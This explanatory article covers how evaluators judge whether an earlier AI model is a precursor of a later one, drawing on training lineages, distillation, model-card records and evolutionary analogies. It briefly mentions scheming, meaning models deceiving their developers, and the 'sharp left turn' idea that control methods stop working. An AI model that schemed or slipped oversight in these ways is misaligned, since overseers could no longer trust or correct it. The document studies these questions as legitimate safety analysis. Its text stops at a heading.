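# How to tell whether an earlier AI model is a precursor of a later one

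## What a precursor model is and why evaluators need to know

A precursor model is an earlier artificial intelligence (AI) model that passed on its weights, training data or development recipe to a later one. Evaluators test what AI models can do, and when a new model appears they usually start by looking at how the last one scored. Google DeepMind has made this a policy. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the company's public data sheet for that model, describes a "safety buffer". If a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level either.

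This kind of inference is sound only if the two models are related in a way that passes the capability in question from one to the other. Product names and release order are not enough to establish this.

### How a series of models comes about

A language model produces text by calculating with billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Many developers don't publish the details of their training, but the Allen Institute for AI documented one of its series stage by stage in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The team first trained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. They then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, followed by another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to prepare it for long documents. The result was a base model, which is a model that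 has finished its first, general training but hasn't yet been adapted to a use. During training, the team saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which testers can run like finished models.

Developers adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further from its current weights. The Olmo 3 team used its base model to make Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer; Instruct models, which answer briefly and directly; and RL-Zero models, which were made by applying reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) directly to the base.

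Developers also merge models by combining the weights of two or more into one, so a merged model has several parents. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the team ran the second stage twice in parallel and merged the results. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the procedure for the preceding generation, in which the team repeated a stage with the data in different random orders and averaged the resulting models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) covers a family of 143 models that descend, through fine-tuning and merging, from a single checkpoint, Qwen 2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba.

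In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They can do this without using the teacher's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned other companies' models, including Qwen2.5 models in four sizes and a Llama 3.1 model from Meta, on answers from its reasoning model R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen students were trained on about 800,000 samples.

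Finally, the developer picks one set of weights and releases it under a version name. The name is a label for customers and is not evidence of descent. DeepSeek named its student models DeepSeek-R1-Distill, after the teacher, although their weights came from Qwen and Llama. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", although its number suggests that it continues Gemini 2.5 Pro and the card introduces it as the next generation of the series. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, is based on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that the same is true of every later model in the Gemini 3 Pro family. When a model's weights are secret, outsiders can learn its descent only from the developer's own records.

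### Weights, data and recipe

In outline, a training run is a function with three inputs:

θ = Train(θ₀, D, R)

Here θ is the finished weights, θ₀ is the weights at the start of the run (random numbers if the developer trains from scratch), D is the training data, and R is the recipe, meaning the architecture, the data mix proportions and the training procedure. An earlier model can influence any of the inputs θ₀, D and R.

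A later model inherits weights if its initial weights, θ₀, come from an earlier model. Researchers who map model families often count only this kind of inheritance. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the public model repository Hugging Face, treats a model as derived only if it takes over another's weights, and expressly excludes models that merely use the same architecture or code. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) likewise builds its trees only from fine-tuning steps, and defines a model's ancestors as all the models on the path from the root of the tree down to it. But a model that inherits weights also implicitly inherits its ancestors' training data, as Horwitz and colleagues point out in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

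A model can also supply training data to a later model without passing on its weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI first trained R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. The developers had it work through thousands of problems, kept the correct and legible attempts, and had people and another model rewrite them. They used the results as R1's first training data, but started R1 from the weights of V3-Base, not R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that a later phase of R1's training restarted from V3-Base rather than from the checkpoint that the first two phases had produced. That checkpoint still supplied about 600,000 worked answers, which made up much of the final model's training text.

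Such a transfer can happen without anyone intending it. DeepSeek-AI observed that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have acquired knowledge indirectly. Comparing weights will not reveal this kind of transfer. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) scored pairs of models on how similar their weights were. On its benchmarks, the score separated fine-tuned, merged and compressed descendants from unrelated models without error, but distilled models scored as unrelated.

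*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clean case of a model that shares much of an earlier model's recipe but took none of its weights. The new model was trained with largely the same settings as Olmo 3 and, for the middle stage, data from the Olmo 3 project. In three quarters of its layers, another mechanism replaced attention, which a model uses to look back over its text. After the middle stage, the two models still scored similarly in mathematics (59.8 for Olmo 3 and 61.2 for Olmo Hybrid) and code (32.1 and 32.9). They were further apart (70.9 and 76.9) on a test with documents of 64,000 tokens, where the changed layers matter more, when the same method was used to extend both models to long documents.

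### Working definitions and an example family

The word "precursor" has no settled meaning when applied to models. Evaluators mostly use it for a capability or a test. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) uses it for tests of simpler reasoning skills. Apollo had designed these tests to give early warning of scheming, which is deceptive behaviour by a model whose goals conflict with those of its developers or users. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, use it for traits such as persistence and adaptability, which they suspect are necessary for autonomous work. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses it for a signal inside a model in training, which rose before the capability did in all seven public series of checkpoints examined. None of these uses defines a precursor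 model, so this reference gives its own definitions below.

A precursor is an earlier model that passed weights, training data or a training recipe to a later one, so its results are evidence about the later one. How strong that evidence is remains an open question, and it may be very weak for a given capability. A side branch is a model that shares an ancestor with the later model but is not its ancestor. A dead end is a model that has not passed weights, data or a recipe to any later model, though this could change if someone reuses its weights. A model's lineage is the chain of models its developers used to produce it.

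The worked examples use five invented models. A developer trains Base-1 and fine-tunes it twice, into Chat-1 for conversation and Code-1 for programming. Later it trains Base-2 from scratch, using Base-1's recipe at a larger scale. It then fine-tunes Base-2 into Chat-2, partly on answers that Chat-1 produced. Nobody builds anything on Code-1.

Chat-1 is a precursor of Chat-2 by data but not by weights. Chat-2 started from the weights of Base-2, which started from random numbers, so Chat-2 could not have inherited weights from Chat-1. (R1-Zero and R1 are related in much the same way, except that DeepSeek's two models share a base.) Base-1 is a precursor of Base-2 by recipe alone. Code-1 is a dead end, and it is also a side branch relative to Chat-2, because Code-1 and Chat-2 both go back to Base-1. Someone who counted only weights would find no connection between the two generations.

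### Descent and predictive value

Whether the later model inherited anything from the earlier one is a separate question from whether the earlier model's scores help predict the later one's, and the answers can differ. The blogger manlius writes that, among public models, descendants of one ancestor may come to behave differently, while unrelated models may acquire similar capabilities.

A model's score also depends on the test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such assessments of the most advanced models as a search for capabilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as by helping someone develop biological weapons. The result varies with elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. R1-Zero solved 77.9%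 of the problems in AIME, a 2024 American mathematics competition, when testers scored single answers, and 86.7% when they took the most frequent of several. The result also varies with the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and attempts. In Google DeepMind's published comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on a test of command-line work in one harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's own. To interpret a score, evaluators also need a baseline, a result to compare it with, such as that of chance, a human or an earlier model. If the baseline is an earlier model and the harness has since changed, part of the apparent progress may come from the harness.

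The table below gives an example of each combination of descent and prediction. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles. The Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale.

| | Earlier scores are informative | Earlier scores tell little or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The later model inherited something | Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid in mathematics: 59.8 and 61.2 | Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2: 31.1% and 77.1% |
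| No known inheritance | OpenAI's o1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index: 142.7 and 144.6 | Code-1 and Chat-2 in programming |

The right-hand entry for Gemini would move to the left on a different test. On MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images and text together, the two models scored 81.0% and 80.5%, so Gemini 3 Pro would have been an excellent guide to the later model. R1-Zero was likewise a good guide to R1 in competition mathematics, where they scored 77.9% and 79.8%, but a poor one in following instructions, where they scored 46.6% and 83.3%. Evaluators therefore have to establish predictive value separately for each capability.

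Rival companies released o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about three and a half months apart. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models gain 14 points a year on its index. At that rate, a successor to o1 would score about 146.7 by the time Gemini 2.5 Pro was released, which is within the 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, 142.6 to 147.3. This is an illustration, not a successful forecast, because Epoch AI already had both models' results when it estimated the trend. Still, when competitors use similar methods at the same time, evaluators can learn about one competitor's model from another's, even if neither model descends from the other.

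An evaluator who mistakes Code-1 for a precursor of Chat-2 bases the forecast on a dead end, a branch that Chat-2 did not come from. Suppose that Base-1 solves 20 of 100 programming tasks and Code-1 solves 60. Extending that trend gives 80 or more for the next model. The developer may then hold back Chat-2, or add heavy safeguards, because of a skill it does not have: Chat-2 never received Code-1's special training and solves only 35. The same mistake with a weaker branch is more dangerous, because the evaluator then expects capabilities to arrive later than they do. In Epoch AI's figures, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6, so a forecaster who extended the slower trend would have been 16 points too low after two years. Models without reasoning training are not strictly dead ends, since R1 was built from one, but theirs was the wrong trend to extend.

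The opposite mistake is to overlook a warning sign in a true precursor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which OpenAI measured but did not find alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality, which had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI describes a loop in which models' outputs become training data. This would be inheritance by data, although OpenAI does not establish which model wrote the examples. A verbal habit is a tendency rather than a capability, but a more serious trait could pass to a later model in the same way.

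In Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one, which was enough to meet the alert threshold. The company therefore ran additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which proved more capable than its precursor but still fell short of the critical level.

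## What evolutionary comparisons contribute and where they fail

Palaeontologists have a problem much like the evaluator's. When they find two similar species of different ages, they have to decide whether the younger descends from the older or both descend from an undiscovered third. Only some of the concepts they use for this apply well to AI models. Some writers on AI also cite the rise of humans as evidence that a descendant may do things that no test of its ancestor would have revealed.

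### Transitional fossils and sister groups

A transitional fossil combines older traits with newer ones. *Miniaturization during a Silurian environmental crisis generated the modern brittle star* (Thuy, Eriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes one from the Swedish island of Gotland. The fossil, *Ophiopetagno paicei*, is a brittle star (a slender-armed relative of the starfish) that lived about 428.5 million years ago. It still had the groove spines of older groups, but its arm plates had a notch otherwise found only in the group that includes all living brittle stars.

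Such a fossil shows that a combination of traits existed, and roughly when, but it doesn't show that living species descend from the fossil species. Their real ancestor may have been a close relative with the same traits, and the fossil species may have died out without descendants. Palaeontologists therefore usually claim only that two species are sister groups, meaning that they are each other's closest relatives among the species compared. The two share an ancestor, but neither has to be that ancestor, and nobody needs to have found it.

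Donoghue and Yang (2016), in *The evolution of methods for establishing evolutionary timescales*, explain why naming an ancestor is hard. In a few groups with a very rich fossil record, such as the single-celled foraminifera, researchers can follow one form through the rock layers as it gradually becomes another. The records of most groups have too many gaps for that. The evidence for ancestry is also negative, because a plausible ancestor has the older traits of its group but no peculiar traits of its own. A peculiarity that the supposed descendant lacks would suggest a separate branch. But a fossil may lack peculiarities only because the parts that had them decayed. Some theorists object to naming ancestral species at all, arguing that new species arise from populations, so at most some part of an older species can be the ancestor.

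Refusing to name ancestors can also lead to errors. Two sister lineages begin at the same time, when their common ancestor splits. If a palaeontologist finds species A in old rocks and species B only in much younger ones, and treats them as sisters, B's lineage must have existed since the split without leaving a known fossil until those younger rocks. Palaeontologists call this gap a ghost lineage. If A was in fact B's ancestor, the ghost lineage never existed. Donoghue and Yang warn of the opposite error, that methods which look for ancestors in order to close gaps may hide real ones.

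### How likely a fossil is to be an ancestor

Newer methods replace the yes-or-no judgement with a probability. Standard software used to place every sampled species at the tip of a branch, so it could appear as a relative of the others but never as their ancestor. *Bayesian Inference of Sampled Ancestor Trees for Epidemiology and Fossil Calibration* (Gavryushkina, Welch and colleagues, 2014) presents a program that can also place a species partway along a branch, where it is called a sampled ancestor.

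The method assumes a simplified history called the fossilized birth-death process, which starts with one lineage. Every lineage splits in two at a rate λ, dies out at a rate μ and leaves fossils that are later found at a rate ψ. Researchers then ignore all branches that left no finds and can hope to reconstruct the tree that remains. The program samples a very large number of possible trees in proportion to how well they fit the species' traits, their ages and the assumed process. If a fossil sits partway along a branch in 300 of 1,000 sampled trees, the estimated probability that it is an ancestor, immediate or distant, of another species in the analysis is 30%.

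Before anyone looks at a fossil's traits, the probability that it is a sampled ancestor is 1 − p₀(t), where t is the fossil's age and p₀(t) is the probability that a lineage alive at that time left nothing later for researchers to find. A fossil is therefore more likely to be a sampled ancestor if it is old, if its group multiplies quickly and if the record is well sampled. Gavryushkina and colleagues also apply the method to epidemics, where each sample is a virus from one patient, and add a term for patients who stop infecting others once a doctor has sampled them. The term is unnecessary for fossils and would be unnecessary for models too, because a developer can keep building on a model after releasing it.

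The results depend on the assumed rates. Donoghue and Yang point out that an analysis assuming a low rate of fossil finds and a high extinction rate tends to place fossils on extinct side branches. They also describe how the estimated age of the last common ancestor of living Hymenoptera (wasps, bees and ants) fell from 309 to 252 million years when researchers changed only their assumption about how they had sampled the living species.

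A separate calculation shows how often an ancestor and its descendant should both turn up in a collection. Thuy and colleagues measure the completeness of the record, meaning the share of extinct species that researchers have found at least once, as

Φ = ψ / (μ + ψ)

where ψ is the sampling rate and μ the extinction rate. The formula describes a race. A new species will either leave a find or die out first, and the find comes first in a share ψ/(μ + ψ) of cases. If finding one species doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the chance of having sampled both members of an ancestor-descendant pair is Φ².

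Suppose species last a million years on average and leave one find per million years. Then ψ equals μ, so Φ = 0.5 and Φ² = 0.25. Palaeontologists would know half the species but have both members of only a quarter of the ancestor-descendant pairs. To have 81% of the pairs, they would need 90% of the species, which takes nine finds in the lifetime of an average species. Φ² describes a whole collection, not the probability that two particular fossils are ancestor and descendant, since a well-sampled collection also contains many cousins.

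The evidence that *Ophiopetagno paicei* was an ancestor is unusually clear. Thuy and colleagues compared 25 species and other groups on 68 traits, and all 1,500 of the trees they kept showed it as the ancestor of *Muldaster haakei*, a smaller brittle star from the same island that lived some 400,000 years later. Six further analyses with different assumptions placed the key species in the same positions. They nonetheless regard the case as an exception. They write that many species look like ancestors because fossils usually have too little resolution to show more than a few extinct side branches, and that when finer resolution reveals those branches, the apparent ancestors almost always turn out not to have been ancestors.

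Madzia and Cau (2017), in *Inferring ‘weak spots’ in phylogenetic trees*, got a more typical result for mosasaurs and their close relatives, predatory marine reptiles of the Late Cretaceous. In 95% of their trees, between 0 and 5 species (at most 11% of those analyzed) were sampled ancestors, and the support for each ancestor was weak. Madzia and Cau think even these numbers are probably too high, because their list of traits left out any trait found in only one species. Without its unique traits in the data, a species seems not to have changed since it split off, so the program can wrongly identify it as an ancestor.

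Specialists broadly accept that *Australopithecus anamensis*, an early relative of humans, was the ancestor of *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the skeleton known as Lucy. The published dates are 4.2 to 3.9 million years ago for *anamensis* and 3.7 to 3.0 million for *afarensis*, so the first species appears to have ended before the second began. But the first and last known fossils rarely mark a species' real beginning and end. Van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, estimated the true ranges by allowing for undiscovered fossils. In one version of their analysis, *anamensis* lasted until about 3.50 million years ago and *afarensis* began about 3.85 million years ago, so the two overlapped for some 350,000 years.

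The overlap doesn't rule out ancestry. But if *anamensis* was still there after *afarensis* appeared, the whole species cannot have turned into *afarensis* (anagenesis). One population must have split off while the rest carried on (budding). Thuy and colleagues add that an incomplete record makes budding look like anagenesis, because gaps hide the overlap.

### The same ideas applied to AI models

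In the example family, Chat-1 and Code-1 are sister groups because the developer fine-tuned both from Base-1. A model that partly succeeds at a task is the counterpart of a transitional fossil. It proves that the partial capability can exist and may show what it looks like, but the later model may have acquired the full capability in another way. The objection that only part of a species can be an ancestor also applies. A developer may serve several sets of weights under one name over a year and use only one of them in making the successor, in which case an evaluator who tested a different set tested a close relative of the ancestor.

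The choice of tests can introduce a direct equivalent of the bias that Madzia and Cau describe. Suppose evaluators compare Base-1, Code-1 and Chat-2 only on reading and arithmetic, and Code-1's scores fall between those of the other two. Code-1 then looks like a stage on the way to Chat-2. A programming test, on which Code-1 scores far above the other two, reveals a peculiarity that suggests Code-1 is a separate branch. This isn't proof, because later training can weaken a skill, so a true ancestor may have been better at something than its descendant.

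Unreleased checkpoints are AI's equivalent of ghost lineages. Outsiders who see only Base-2 and then Chat-2 may think a capability jumped suddenly, even though the developer saved many checkpoints in between and could watch it rise gradually. Outsiders wouldn't know about the intermediate checkpoint whose answers were used to train DeepSeek's R1 if DeepSeek-AI had not described it. An apparent jump between two releases is therefore weak evidence of a jump during training. The warning about hiding real gaps also applies here, so an evaluator shouldn't assume without evidence that the change was gradual.

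The completeness formula is harder to apply to AI models. If Φ is taken as the share of a developer's models that outsiders can test, then at Φ = 0.5 they would have both parent and child in a quarter of cases, but only if the developer chooses which models to release at random. If a company releases all its chat models and none of its base models, Φ may be 0.5, yet outsiders will never have both a chat model and the base model whose weights it started from. If a company releases one whole family and keeps another, equally large one secret, Φ is also 0.5, but outsiders have half of the pairs. For models, Φ² can illustrate why complete parent-child pairs are available less often than single models, but it can't reliably estimate how many pairs are missing.

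Biologists call it pseudoextinction when a species disappears from the record because its lineage turned into something with a new name. A retired model whose descendants are still in use is in a similar position. If the developer withdraws Chat-1 on the day it launches Chat-2, Chat-1's answers still helped form Chat-2, and its old test results are still evidence about a precursor. Withdrawing Code-1 is closer to true extinction. An evaluator can't use a list of discontinued products to tell these cases apart. An older model that stays on sale beside a newer one can also be its precursor, just as *anamensis* probably lived on beside *afarensis*.

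Convergence is similarity that arises without common descent, and it misleads palaeontologists most when they have little evidence. Donoghue and Yang give the example of the earliest cartilaginous fishes, the group that includes sharks. Researchers identify them by canals in the necks of isolated scales, and can't be sure that such canals evolved only once. A matching score on one benchmark is about as weak as evidence of common descent. Two developers who separately train their models on competition problems, with a reward for correct answers, will probably both get models that are good at mathematics. Evaluators who want to establish descent therefore need independent evidence from records or weights. Convergence can itself be useful for forecasting, as with o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

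### Limits of the biological analogy

More than a thousand arm plates of *Ophiopetagno paicei* survive from Gotland, but palaeontologists can't experiment on the living animal or study its behaviour. An evaluator who has Base-1's weights can still run the model exactly as it ran when it finished training, on a test written since and in the same harness as Chat-2. The evaluator can also fine-tune a copy to see what Base-1 could have become. This is possible only while someone keeps the weights and grants access to them. After a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can reinterpret its old scores but can't rerun the tests.

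An evolutionary tree also gives each lineage only one parent, whereas merging and distillation can give a model several. In the example family, two routes lead from Base-1 to Chat-2, because Base-1's recipe went into Base-2 and its weights went into Chat-1. A tree can't show both. Biologists have a similar problem with plants that hybridise and bacteria that exchange genes, so they draw networks instead. Methods that assume a tree can still reconstruct chains of fine-tuning, but they will leave out some of the parents of merged or distilled models.

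The largest difference is that developers choose what to keep, while natural selection has no plan for the next species. DeepSeek-AI, for example, selected which of R1-Zero's answers would go into R1's training. Developers can also return to an old checkpoint when a line of training disappoints them, or revive a dead end. If the developer of the example family used Code-1's solutions to train a future Chat-3, Code-1 would become a precursor years after everyone had dismissed it, which is impossible for an extinct species. The rates λ, μ and ψ, at which lineages split, die out and leave finds, have no stable counterpart in such decisions, because a developer may ignore programming for two generations and then devote most of a training run to it.

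Evolution gives little support to the idea that close descent means small change. Thuy and colleagues estimated how fast traits changed along each branch of their tree. The fastest branch, at almost 25 times the average rate, connects *Ophiopetagno paicei* to *Muldaster haakei*, the pair with the best evidence of direct descent. This branch coincides with a mass extinction, during which the animals became much smaller and their arms simpler, so the ancestor would have been a poor guide to the descendant's body.

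### Could tests of the ancestor have foreseen humans?

Humans are a well-known case of a descendant that surpassed its ancestors. Chimpanzees, the usual comparison, are the closest living relatives of humans, not their ancestors. The two lines share a common ancestor that died out millions of years ago, and both have been changing for the same length of time since they split. A psychologist who tests chimpanzees to learn about that ancestor is therefore testing a side branch, in the terms used for models.

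The argument doesn't depend on the exact ancestor, though. An observer who had tested any ape of that period on tools, memory and social learning would hardly have predicted writing or spaceflight. Some writers on AI safety expect a similar change in AI, which they call the "sharp left turn", where a model's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept earlier models under control stop working. If they are right, an earlier model's scores could be reassuring and still not apply to the generation in which this happens.

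Quintin Pope rejects this use of evolution in a post that won first prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. In his account, what an animal learned during its life was mostly lost when it died, and only slow genetic change carried over. Culture then let humans pass on part of what they had learned. Learning within a lifetime is vastly faster than genetic change, so suddenly being able to accumulate it made humans enormously more efficient, and he thinks this explains the human jump. AI developers don't throw away what a model learns in training, so he sees no similar gain available to them.

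Pope argues that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build a second learning process inside the first, with its own goals that are not defined in terms of human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to fitting cars with landmines as hubcaps. He concludes that if forecasters understand the mechanism behind the human jump and it does not apply to AI, they have no reason to cite evolution.

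Pope thinks rapid progress could still happen if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out new training data that gives them new capabilities. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump and to produce abilities that are less general. He also thinks developers could study both routes beforehand by experimenting on existing systems.

His account of the human past is open to doubt. Many animals learn from their parents and so pass on some knowledge across generations, yet none built a civilisation. Possible explanations for why knowledge accumulated rapidly only in humans include language, larger groups, and competition between individuals trying to outwit one another. As long as researchers disagree about the cause, nobody can be certain that AI development lacks it.

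*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* grants that Pope draws some good distinctions but disputes his conclusion. Its author considers the three conditions too strict. He argues that it makes no difference whether a developer creates an inner learning process on purpose, that the figure of "billions" seems arbitrary, and that the outer process can lose control just by being too weak. He also finds that the two routes Pope leaves open closely resemble human culture. AI systems that help train other AI systems are like humans working out how to teach each other, and AI systems that look for useful training data are like humans preparing lessons for their children. If such systems could work at the level of human researchers, in many copies and at machine speed, he sees no reason why progress couldn't accelerate by orders of magnitude.

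The reply's most general objection is that the abrupt rise of civilisation must count as evidence against gradual AI progress. If civilisation had instead developed through slow and steady gains over millions of years, people would surely have taken that as a sign that AI will progress gradually too.

As a point of logic this is correct, but it leaves open how much the evidence is worth. In the terms of probability theory, let H be the hypothesis that the next generation of models will make a sudden jump, and E the abrupt rise of humans. Then

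odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Pope's argument is a good reason to give the human case little weight, but it doesn't justify giving it none. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a jump a 10% probability. If E is five times as likely when H is true as when it is false, the probability rises to about 36%. If Pope has identified most of the cause, the human story would have happened in much the same way whatever AI turns out to do, so the ratio might be only 1.2 and the probability would rise to about 12%. Evolution would provide no evidence only if the ratio were exactly 1, which would require complete confidence in his explanation.

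If Pope is right, an earlier model's scores remain a fair guide as long as the sources of improvement stay the same. Evaluators should therefore look for changes in those sources, above all for AI systems that do research or generate the next model's training data. If the reply is right, they should look for the same changes but expect a larger effect, and leave a wider margin even before the changes appear. The reply's author also objects to the idea that experiments on present systems will reveal what applies to more general ones, because it already assumes that nothing important changes in between. The objection applies equally to any test of a precursor, since a low score shows what the precursor could not do, and using it to forecast what a later model can do requires assuming continuity between the two.

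R1-Zero and R1 allow a modest check of Pope's expectation that gains will be limited in range and follow from what developers change, since R1-Zero's output was already used to improve R1. R1 scored barely higher than R1-Zero in competition mathematics but much higher in following instructions, a weakness the developers had worked on. This fits Pope's expectation, but humans designed the process and checked its products, so it is weak evidence about a loop that AI systems run by themselves.

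Steven Byrnes reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He presents the argument from human evolution that capabilities generalise farther than alignment, meaning that a system's skills carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour does. He then argues that human evolution is not a great analogy for the development of AI with general, human-like abilities. He separately discusses "autonomous learning" and the human ability to tell whether ideas fit together.

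In a 2023 comment on Pope's post, Byrnes pointed out that humans and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself, could learn autonomously, while the language models of the day could not. He expected future language models to gain this ability. The contrast is less sharp now. DeepSeek-AI used only trial and reward to train its language model R1-Zero to reason, although people still supplied the problems and a way to check the answers, and the model's weights stopped changing once training ended.

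Byrnes's distinction affects how to interpret a benchmark score, because the score describes a fixed set of weights. If Chat-2 could keep learning while in use, its first-day score would understate what it could do after a month, and comparing it with Chat-1 that day would miss this difference between them. Evaluators would have to measure how quickly each model improves with experience as well as how well it performs at the start. If capabilities generalise farther than alignment, evaluators should also be less confident that a precursor's good conduct will carry over to the later model than that its skills will. Pope, by contrast, expects alignment methods to mostly survive such changes. His critic replies that success with models of similar ability is only slight evidence about much more capable ones.

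If Pope is right about culture, the imagined tests of the apes would have failed because they examined apes individually and over a short period, while the decisive change was in what groups could accumulate over many generations. A suitable test would have given a group a problem, replaced its members one by one, and checked whether the solutions kept improving. Nobody can run that test on the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, but an evaluator can do something similar with Base-1 by giving several copies a shared memory, training new copies on the best of their work, and checking whether the scores level off after a few rounds or keep rising.

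## What records show about descent, and what they omit

Many AI models come with a written statement of which earlier models they were built from, usually provided by the person or company that released them. Evaluators normally start with these statements because they are quick to check. However, developers write them mainly for users, and the standard fields cover inherited weights much better than inherited data or training recipes.

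### Who records a model's parents

In a model card, a developer describes a model's intended use, performance and risks. On Hugging Face, the uploader supplies the card, which has a structured header followed by free text. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page, uploaders can name a "base model" in the header, but they don't have to. Here, "base model" means the immediate parent, even if that parent is itself fine-tuned.

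Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that uploaders enter one parent, or several for a merge. The site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge, an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained and attached to an existing model) or a quantized copy (which stores the parent's weights at lower precision to save memory), unless the uploader specifies this.

Other people can also fill in a missing entry. In *Add base_model*, a discussion thread on the site, julien-c proposed a parent for another user's model on behalf of Hugging Face, and the proposal was accepted. Another user objected that "base model" already had a different meaning in merges. The reply was that the company had chosen to use one field for everything for now.

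Developers give more detail in technical reports, where they describe the training stages, the data and sometimes the models that helped make it. Companies with closed models publish model cards or system cards, which mostly cover test results and safeguards. A card may include a sentence on descent, as Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3 Pro does, but outsiders can't check it against the weights.

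Suppose the developer of the example family uploaded all five models and filled in every field correctly. Chat-2's entry would name Base-2. Base-2's entry would be empty because Base-2 started from random numbers. A program that read only this field would therefore put the two generations in separate trees. Readers would learn that Chat-1 generated some of Chat-2's training answers only if the developer mentioned it in a report or in the dataset description.

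Most real records are less complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a licence audit, covers 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, of which 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Estimates of how many models have a model card conflict. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that over 60% have none, whereas Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67%. The second count covers a larger collection, which may explain part of the gap. Popular models are much better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counts 498 cards among the 500 most downloaded models, although their quality varies widely.

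### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Laufer and colleagues downloaded the metadata of 1.86 million models (structured entries such as licence, language, task and parent) and the text of every model card they could find. They linked each declared parent to its child. In one family, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations. Some other families were nearly 40 generations deep.

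To measure how much relatives resemble each other, Laufer and colleagues treated the metadata as a model's DNA. They kept only fine-tuning links, so that each model had one parent, and turned each model's text into a list of numbers, v. Each number is how often a term occurs in that text, divided by the share of all texts that contain the term. The similarity of two models is then

similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

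which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if the texts have no terms in common. Rare terms count for much more than common ones. If half of all texts contain "english" and one in a hundred contains "medical", a single mention counts 2 for the first word and 100 for the second. A text with both words would have a similarity of only 0.02 to a text with "english" alone.

Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, but that siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings are separated by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. They conclude that fine-tuning changes models in similar directions.

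Labelling may also explain part of the result. Two siblings have the same parent listed in their metadata, so they share a term that the parent's own metadata lacks. Laufer and colleagues also found the pattern when they compared model cards, but cards often include the parent's name too.

They then followed individual traits. For a trait on which a parent has the set of values A and a child has the set B, they defined the rate of change as

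m = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a parent lists English, French and German and its child lists only English, m is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. For a trait with a single value, such as the licence, m is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes.

Licences changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. They tended to change from restrictive commercial terms, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. A permissive licence on the child therefore doesn't rule out a Llama parent. Declared tasks changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes fitted a single order, running roughly from extracting features through translation and text generation to classification and reinforcement learning. The list of declared languages tended to shrink from many to few, usually to English. A parent's model card was on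 average about twice as long as its child's, and the wording of about 30% of derived models' cards indicates that they were generated automatically.

These are changes in what people wrote about the models. A fine-tuned model whose card lists only English may still understand the parent's other languages, because the uploader may have listed only the language of the new training data. Laufer and colleagues didn't measure capabilities, so an evaluator can't tell from their finding about siblings whether a sibling's test scores are a better guide than a parent's.

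### How image understanding spread

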